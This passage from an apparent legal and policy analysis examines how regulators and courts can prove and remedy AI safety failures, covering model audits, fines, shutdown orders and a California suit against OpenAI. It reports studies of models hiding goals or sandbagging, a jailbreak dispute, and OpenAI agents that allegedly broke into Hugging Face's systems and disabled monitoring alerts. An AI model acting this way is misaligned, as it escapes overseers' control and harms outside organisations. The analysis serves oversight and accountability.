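In a passage quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), Barr said his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for. The magazine's article concludes that his account does not withstand technical scrutiny. It also discloses that car makers had since hired its author's company, and that Barr's side had paid the author too. The plaintiffs had strong evidence that the design was weak and that the failure was possible, but much less evidence that it had happened that day. That was enough in a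 civil court.

### Testing AI models

Contag's team could search for the cheat because programmers had written it as code. A model's weights contain no such code, so most of the evidence has to come from running the model, and models can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending prompts to a model is too weak a test, and later experiments mostly support this. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the automated scoring used for training. Of the four teams that tried to discover the goal, the three that could study the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only send prompts failed. Four teams are too few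 to give a reliable success rate.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning could undo even the best of them within 16 steps. The success of such tampering also gave a conservative estimate of how well prompt-based attacks not used in making the estimate would work. An inspector with access to the weights could therefore learn something about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

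But inside access doesn't guarantee an answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had one team train models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team try to identify the deceptive ones. Prompts alone failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker models well. Training on a single correct answer restored the deceptive models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the second team couldn't reliably tell them apart. An enforcer could use this method to measure what a model can do, but not to prove that it had been hiding anything.

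*AuditBench* (2026) complicates the case against outside testing. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours and set an automated investigator to find them. The investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts, though tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped. Together, the experiments suggest that, for now, access to training data and the ability to retrain a model are more useful to an inspector than being able to look at its weights.

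If the evidence against a developer came from retraining its model, the developer would say that the tester had created the fault, much as Toyota could say about the test on Task X. A rule could avoid that argument by stating which modifications count. For example, it could require that a model still refuse to help make a biological weapon after a set amount of fine-tuning.

### What a clean set of tests proves

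Suppose a tester runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a billion uses would produce a million failures.

If software passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests, and that rate would still allow a thousand failures in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of one question count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, and attackers deliberately choose prompts that ordinary users would not write.

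Toyota's tests show that a clean test record can be weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen. Toyota told NASA it had driven 35 million miles in system tests. Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in 1.4 billion miles, counting all makes and all causes. At that rate, Toyota had about a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one event in its tests. It would have needed about 4.2 billion miles for a 95 percent chance.

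If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, an enforcer who runs 3,000 random tests has only a 26 percent chance of catching a failure. Investigators therefore do better to aim tests at likely weak points, as the West Virginia engineers did when they included hills in their emissions tests.

### The standard of proof

In most American civil cases, the party making the claim must prove it by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not true. This standard would ordinarily apply when California's attorney general sues for a penalty under SB 53. Criminal charges require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which prosecutors had against Volkswagen largely because of its internal records and admissions.

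Continental European courts often require stronger proof in civil cases. German judges, for example, must be personally convinced of a fact to a degree that leaves no reasonable doubt, though they need not exclude every conceivable doubt. When the European Commission fines companies under competition law, the EU courts require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of the doubt. The EU courts would probably treat fines under the AI Act similarly, but no such case has reached them.

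Judges also screen technical evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable. Road measurements easily meet this standard, but a new method of detecting deception in a language model might not, particularly if its inventors cannot say how often it flags an honest model as deceptive.

Who has the burden of proof can matter more than the standard. Suppose a law sets a maximum failure rate of one in a million, and the only evidence is 3,000 tests without a failure. If the state must prove a breach, it loses because it has no failure to show. If the developer must prove compliance, as California's November proposals would require, it loses because its tests cannot rule out a failure rate a thousand times the limit.

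### Presumptions under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people injured by defective software to prove their claims. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

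Article 9 deals with evidence that only the manufacturer holds. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. A regulator that proves a breach of a technical safety rule may therefore spare later victims much of the work of proving a defect. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

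The broadest presumption applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving the case despite the disclosure, especially for technical or scientific reasons. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

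In a case like Bookout's, a European claimant could use the skid marks to support a request for the throttle code, and then argue that a software defect was likely without proving which task had stopped running. The change would matter most in countries such as Germany, where the ordinary standard of proof is high, whereas an Oklahoma jury already needed only a probability.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a developer that never logged what its agents did may have nothing to hand over. The claimant would then have to rely on the other presumptions. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to personal property or data, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI. A successful claimant receives compensation, but the manufacturer does not have to change the software.

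## Ordering a change: fines, recalls, injunctions and emergency stops

An enforcer can order a developer to repair a model, delete it or switch it off, in some cases without going to a judge. The table lists the main orders roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Order | Who issues it | Evidence | When it binds | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under the EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach | After preliminary findings and time to reply | Pay up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
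| Civil penalty under SB 53 | California court, in a suit by the attorney general | A breach, more likely than not | After judgment | Pay up to $1 million per violation |
| Binding commitments | European Commission, once the provider offers them | A systemic risk; no finding of breach | When the Commission adopts them | Whatever it offered |
| Measures under Article 93 | European Commission | Depends on the measure | By the deadline in the request | Fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
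| EU interim measures | European Commission | A first-look finding of breach, and urgency | When the Commission notifies the provider | Keep a model off the market, for example |
| Injunction | Court | A proven breach, or a likely one for interim relief | When the judge issues it | Do, or stop doing, specified things |
| Deletion order | US Federal Trade Commission, usually by settlement | Unlawful collection or use of data | By a date in the order | Destroy the data and the models built from it |
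| Export-control letter | US Commerce Department | No public finding | On receipt | Get a licence before any export |
| Emergency shutdown (proposed) | California officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | At once | Halt the model |

### Fines

Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. The reply can be at most 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission can penalize conduct for up to five years afterward. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

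For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes' revenue. California's attorney general would have to prove 1,500 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to match the European fine. SB 53 leaves the courts to decide how to count violations.

Suppose a required safety test would delay a new model by a month, and the model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue. Skipping the test would bring in about $417 million in revenue that month. If the company cared only about money, it would skip the test unless it put the chance of a full European fine above about 28 percent. The Californian penalty would not change its decision even if it were certain to pay. The true break-even point for the European fine is lower, because revenue is not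 profit and a late launch only postpones some sales. A company found in breach can also lose customers.

A single fine does not grow if the company continues the breach. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, addresses this with periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or $6.8 million a day for the same company. Under that law, the Commission ordered the shopping site AliExpress to submit an action plan by 20 October 2026 or risk these penalties, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). The AI Act's article on model providers, as adopted in 2024, provides only for fines. However, a provider that ignores a request to fix its model commits a second breach, and the Commission can fine it again.

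### Commitments and corrective measures

Commitments under Article 93(3) are the quickest formal way to get software changed if the provider is willing. The provider's engineers propose the fix, so officials do not have to design one. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective or the risk changes significantly. Christoph warns that providers will draw their own conclusions if the first dialogues end in vague assurances. The Commission closes the case without finding a breach, so people harmed by the model have no ruling to cite in their own claims.

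If the provider offers nothing, the Commission can request measures. The European Commission's text of Article 93(1) lists three kinds, and their conditions differ in a way that matters for safety:

- The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training-data summaries and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU.
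- It may request steps to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU.
- It may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which requires providers to test the most advanced models, reduce their risks and secure them. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can make the provider add a safeguard, and it has not yet announced an evaluation. The third and most drastic item is subject only to the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. EU law also requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that works, so a provider could challenge a withdrawal if a filter would have been enough. The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip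 this in an emergency.

For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from users or disabling it. The two hardly differ for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can do both by refusing requests from Europe. If users have downloaded the weights, a recall depends on every user deleting their copies.

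### Interim measures

A full EU investigation can take years, so Article 5 of the procedural regulation lets the Commission issue a binding decision before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first look points to a breach, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The regulation expressly mentions stopping a model from reaching the market, and it sets no limit on how long the order lasts.

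The Commission has not used this power, but it has a similar one in competition law, and the recent case against Meta shows how long such an order can take. Meta had barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. According to *Reaching tipping point*, an article by the law firm Hausfeld, the Commission opened proceedings on 4 December 2025 and warned Meta of possible interim measures on 9 February 2026. Meta let the rivals back in March for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban and sent a second warning in April. It issued the order on 9 June, 187 days after opening proceedings. Meta then had five working days to comply, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*.

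That was fast by the Commission's standards. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* recounts that it had last used the power in 2019, and before that in 2001, when the EU's General Court suspended the order. In competition cases the Commission must show a risk of damage that is both serious and irreparable, and Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* calls the burden of proof fairly high. The AI regulation drops the word "irreparable", and an agent attacking other companies' computers is plainly more urgent than a dispute over fees. But even if the Commission took a tenth as long as it did with Meta, it would need more than two weeks, and OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days.

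A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to issue interim orders. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the articles on model providers allow the Commission to request measures but do not mention interim orders. The Commission created those in an implementing regulation, which is meant to fill in procedure, and the EU courts can annul an implementing regulation that goes further than the law it implements. The Commission would argue that an interim order is part of the procedure leading to a fine. A judge might well accept this argument for a short launch delay but be more sceptical of it for a year-long ban.

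### Deleting a model

The FTC has made companies destroy models that they built with data they had misused or should not have had. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, collected Facebook users' data by deception and did not answer the FTC's complaint. In 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms that originated from it. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, used customers' pictures to develop facial-recognition software. It also kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. In a 2021 settlement it agreed to delete the pictures from closed accounts and any models it had developed with customers' images.

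In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about a weight-loss app that collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff followed or accused customers whom the software had wrongly matched. A 2023 settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models built from them.

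A deletion order takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, which a small fine does not do. But none of these companies fought the demand in court, so the cases do not settle how far the FTC's power extends. The reasoning also fits safety rules badly, because Everalbum's models existed only because it had used the pictures, while skipping a hacking test does not change a model's weights. A judge would probably see deletion as excessive when the developer can still run the test and fix any problems it finds. A legislature that wants deletion as a remedy for dangerous models should say so in the statute.

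Deletion also costs far more for a frontier model than for a photo app. No method reliably removes one set of data from a trained model without affecting the rest, so the developer would have to retrain from scratch. At the speeds assumed earlier, repeating a run of 10^26 operations would take 20,000 chips about 145 days. The order must also cover the model's descendants, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and an order that named only the original weights would leave the small ones running. The FTC's phrase "derived from" probably includes them, but someone still has to identify them, and an outsider has trouble confirming that no copy survives.

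### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

The fastest withdrawal of AI models so far happened under an export control law. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

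*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that, under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. The bureau does not have to propose a rule, invite comments or go to a judge, and it had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A company that deliberately ignores the letter commits a crime, and its executives risk prison, which helps explain why Anthropic obeyed an order it thought mistaken.

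The two sides disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said that, in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. The government has not published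 evidence that would settle the dispute.

The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its order covered foreigners from every country. Export law also treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's users receive answers without ever seeing the weights or the source code, and the bureau had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a rival could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though an expert can partly reconstruct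 the source code from it. A customer raised these objections in a lawsuit on 23 June.

The department lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

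Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would remain restricted to approved American organisations. These promises resemble the commitments that the European Commission can accept, but the two sides negotiated them in private while the company's main products were offline. Other developers cannot tell from these promises what would have kept Fable 5 on the market.

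### Licensing without a licensing law

The June order gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate with the government before releasing a model. Ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models for review. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after a similar government request.

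In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing system. Because the text is secret, outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. A developer cannot easily challenge such a system in court, because officials can answer that the developer agreed to take part.

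Some critics of the order still wanted the government to have a role. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst version of a licensing regime because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds, and Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. The Atlantic Council's article recommends that officials write a finding of broad, continuing harm before they suspend a widely used model, send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewal. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days, but the written finding would have forced officials to state which capability worried them. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing what they find if enforcement is tied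 to voluntary reviews.

### California's proposed shutdown power

According to UA.News, California's November proposals would explicitly allow state officials to order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it during a challenge. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

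The state would act only when a company could not or would not. Developers would have to work with the cloud companies that run their models to prepare procedures for shutting down training runs, autonomous agents and customers' access, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent bodies would regularly test the procedures, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Newsom's September order had already revived the idea from SB 1047, which he vetoed, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters.

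The argument for making shutdown orders binding before review is that an agent can copy itself or attack a hospital before a court can hold a hearing. American law has long allowed this in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) it upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, noting that the law gave the operator a quick way to ask for relief. A shutdown statute that set judges a similarly short deadline would have a good chance of surviving a due-process challenge.

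Companies can also now stop a model quickly. OpenAI said in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. After the alarm of 19 July, however, its staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. Most of the delay therefore came from people having to notice the alarm, understand it and decide what to do. A state order would add more people to that process.

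The July incident also shows how narrow the power would be. The state learned of the break-in when the public did, after OpenAI had begun to stop the test, so officials would have had nothing left to order. In support of a federal shutdown law, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) stresses that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. That is a good argument for monitoring, because officials can use a shutdown power only once they know there is something to shut down.

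The power would be most useful against a company that knows of a danger and refuses to act. Sacks described Anthropic that way in June, which makes the dispute a fair test of California's wording. An official might have met the standard if the government was right about the cyber weapon, but the evidence fell far short of it if Anthropic was right. The official would have had to decide within hours, based on technical claims that outside experts disputed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that nobody has defined what evidence would justify an order or tested the shutdown procedures.

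If a court took five days to overturn a wrongful order, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that depended on a single model could lose up to $685 million, and its customers would lose a service that some of them use for urgent work. The requirement to choose the least restrictive measure reduces this risk, because an order might only cut an agent's internet access or suspend one capability while the rest of the model kept running. An order should also require the developer to save the contents of its machines before switching them off, since a shutdown could erase evidence investigators need.

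An order also cannot reach every copy of a model. California's report concedes that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan. The federal AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency order the leading developers to build in ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. This would not protect anyone from a copy that its developer no longer controls, and CyberScoop, in an article explaining the bill, doubts that the problem is so simple.

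### Ordering code stopped and ordering code written

A judge can issue a prohibitory injunction, which forbids an act, or a mandatory injunction, which requires one. Several American appeals courts demand a clearer case for a mandatory injunction before trial than for a prohibitory one, because a mandatory injunction changes the existing situation before anyone has won. The difference matters more for software, because a company can switch off a server in a minute on an instruction the judge can understand, whereas writing new code takes skilled people and nobody can be sure beforehand that it will work.

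A 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI depended on this difference. The FBI was investigating a shooting in San Bernardino, California, in which 14 people died, and had a warrant to search an iPhone used by one of the attackers. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode and made the user wait between guesses. On 16 February, a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to supply software that would disable both protections and let a computer enter the guesses. Each guess took the phone about 0.08 seconds, so a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

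The software did not exist, and Apple estimated that six to ten of its staff would need two to four weeks to write it. Judge Pym had relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The government pointed to a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialled. Apple replied that the telephone company had only supplied equipment and lines it already had, while the FBI wanted Apple's engineers to create a product that Apple considered dangerous to all its customers. Apple also argued that code is speech, which the government may not compel.

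No higher court decided who was right. On 29 February, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drugs case, partly because Congress had considered such a power and not granted it. In late March, the government told the California court that an outside party had got into the phone and that it no longer needed Apple's help.

An AI developer that breaks a safety rule has less ground to resist an order than Apple had, because nobody had accused Apple of an offence. Courts regularly make wrongdoers repair the damage they cause, and a legislature can write the duty into a statute, which would avoid arguments over the All Writs Act of 1789. Such an order is still hard to enforce. If a judge orders a developer to "train the model to refuse requests for cyberattacks", the company may try hard and fail, and the judge must then decide whether it disobeyed or the task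 was too difficult.

Enforcers can avoid much of this by ordering the company to stop until it has met a condition. A judge might forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests on any machine until an independent engineer has confirmed that the machine cannot reach the internet. The company chooses how to write the code, and it bears the cost of each day's delay. Volkswagen's 2016 settlement in the United States worked similarly. The company had to offer to buy back its cars, and it could offer owners a repair instead only after regulators approved it.

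An order to switch software off does not work when people cannot do without it, for instance when a hospital's system has a security hole but shutting it down would endanger patients. Someone then has to write a patch, and if the company refuses, the state needs the means to write it itself. Prosecutors raised that possibility in the Apple case, suggesting in a March 2016 court filing that if Apple did not want to do the work, it could hand over the phone's source code and the secret key with which it signs its software. Apple treated the suggestion as a threat, because anyone with both could make any iPhone accept altered software as Apple's own.

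## Why court proceedings are slow, and when they are fast

When an enforcer needs a court to order a change in software, the developer can usually carry on as before until a judge has heard the case. In American federal courts, the median civil trial in the year to September 2025 started 34.8 months after the plaintiff filed suit, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*. California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, could let a judge change how a frontier developer tests unreleased models, but it has only just begun.

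### What California has asked for

California sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests models and of letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

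The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials stop harm to a whole community, such as a blocked road or a factory's foul smell. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

California wants injunctions requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the judge counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, about four minutes of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year.

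A judge could instead count each misleading communication separately, as one did in the California attorney general's earlier suit against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh. The penalty was $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total, which an appeals court cut to $302 million in 2022. OpenAI published its safety statements for anyone to read, so the claim that it misled the public could cost it far more than the claims over the attacks.

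Neither claim relies on SB 53's penalty section, although it allows a penalty 400 times as large per violation as the Unfair Competition Law does. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the attorney general seek that penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a statement the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own safety framework. State officials had already concluded that the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but under SB 53 it would have to show that the broken promise was in the published framework. The SB 53 section also provides only for money, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge issue an injunction.

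A dispute from February 2026 illustrates how little SB 53 demands. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. OpenAI said it had complied.

OpenAI's objection that the state is singling it out would be a weak defence on its own, because an enforcer does not have to sue every offender at once. It could help more against the nuisance claim. If every major laboratory has lost control of agents, OpenAI can argue that its tests met the industry's ordinary standard, although judges do not treat common practice as conclusive.

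### From investigation to appeal

The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The table uses federal cases because federal courts publish more detailed statistics and their cases go through much the same stages. It covers civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, as reported in U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*.

| How far the case had gone when it ended | Cases | Median months from filing |
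|---|---|---|
| No court action | 52,285 | 5.1 |
| Court action, but no pretrial conference | 276,057 | 18.8 |
| During or after the pretrial conference | 25,439 | 15.9 |
| Trial | 1,462 | 30.7 |
| All cases | 355,243 | 15.6 |

Only 0.4 percent of the cases ended at trial. In the rest, the parties settled, the plaintiff gave up or the judge decided on the papers, so an enforcer's bargaining position depends partly on how long each side can afford to wait. (The figure for trials is lower than the 34.8 months given earlier because the two tables count different sets of cases.)

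The investigation is the easiest stage for an enforcer to shorten, because no judge controls its timetable. The attorney general's office spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plan to restructure itself and ended by negotiating concessions, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). This time Rob Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. But he alleges the facts in the complaint "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but may not yet be able to prove. The state will therefore have to do much of the skipped work later in the case.

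OpenAI has 30 days to respond once the state has delivered the papers, so its response was not due before mid-December. It does not have to change anything in the meantime, although Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. A public-interest law non-profit had already sued the company over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Judges often coordinate related cases, which brings in more lawyers and more disputes. The state avoids one of those disputes because the attorney general, unlike a private plaintiff, does not have to show a loss of money or property under the Unfair Competition Law.

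*Motions* come next. OpenAI will probably file a demurrer, arguing that the state would have no case even if every allegation were true. It could argue that public nuisance law does not cover software tests. Oklahoma's Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids. Californian courts have read the doctrine more broadly. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint, in a case that county officials had begun in 2000.

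OpenAI could also argue that SB 53 already settles a developer's obligations to the state. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has permitted, but it also said that failing to forbid conduct is not the same as permitting it. Even a simple motion can take months to decide, because judges have many other cases. In June 2026 the federal court in Manhattan had 624 pending cases per judgeship, according to U.S. Courts.

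*Discovery*, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, is often the longest stage. The state will want records of many test runs. OpenAI will ask for a protective order to keep trade secrets and security flaws out of public view, and its lawyers will review the files to remove legal advice. Each refusal to hand over evidence can lead to another motion.

*Experts* then write reports, respond to the other side's reports and testify about them before trial. Either side can ask the judge to exclude testimony as based on an unreliable method. Few people are qualified to do this work for frontier models. METR and Redwood Research have already studied the July agents, but under limits set by OpenAI, so the state's lawyers may hesitate to rely on them.

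The state has an advantage at trial because a company has no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, as California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020. In federal courts, non-jury trials began a median of 28.6 months after filing, compared with 37.0 months for jury trials. At the non-jury pace, People v. OpenAI would reach trial around April 2029. California law generally requires a plaintiff to bring a case to trial within five years, which here means by November 2031.

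If the state wins, the judge must still design a *remedy*. In the US government's case over Google's search monopoly, the judge found a violation in August 2024 and took another 13 months to decide what Google had to change.

An *appeal* can add years. California sued Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh in May 2016, won in January 2020 and won most of the appeal in April 2022, almost six years after filing. During an appeal, California law normally suspends an injunction that requires the loser to do something new, but not one that forbids something. An order to install a monitoring system would probably be suspended, while an order not to run hacking tests on connected machines would stay in force. Judges classify an order by its effect rather than its wording, so the state cannot keep an order in force just by phrasing it as a prohibition.

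### Two model generations in one lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case in February 2024, and he ruled about 13 months later, letting most of the claims proceed. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) counted more than 1,300 entries on the docket, the court's list of filings and orders, by May 2026. Filings that year included a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a letter about the questioning of an expert. The trial court was still far from a decision.

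When the Times sued, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4 Turbo. The company has since released two new generations, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026, along with several other models. It withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, less than a month after the judge ruled on the motion to dismiss. The newspaper can still collect money for what OpenAI copied years ago, but a safety regulator gains much less from a late victory, because a new safeguard on a withdrawn model benefits nobody.

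At the same pace, OpenAI would be one or two generations past GPT-6 by April 2029. It could then argue that it long ago replaced the test environment that failed in July 2026. That could defeat an injunction, because Californian judges refuse one unless the conduct is reasonably likely to recur. The state can already cite OpenAI's disclosure in October, noted by the Associated Press, that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But the state would have to keep adding newer incidents to its case, and each one would need its own discovery.

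### Whether delay decides cases

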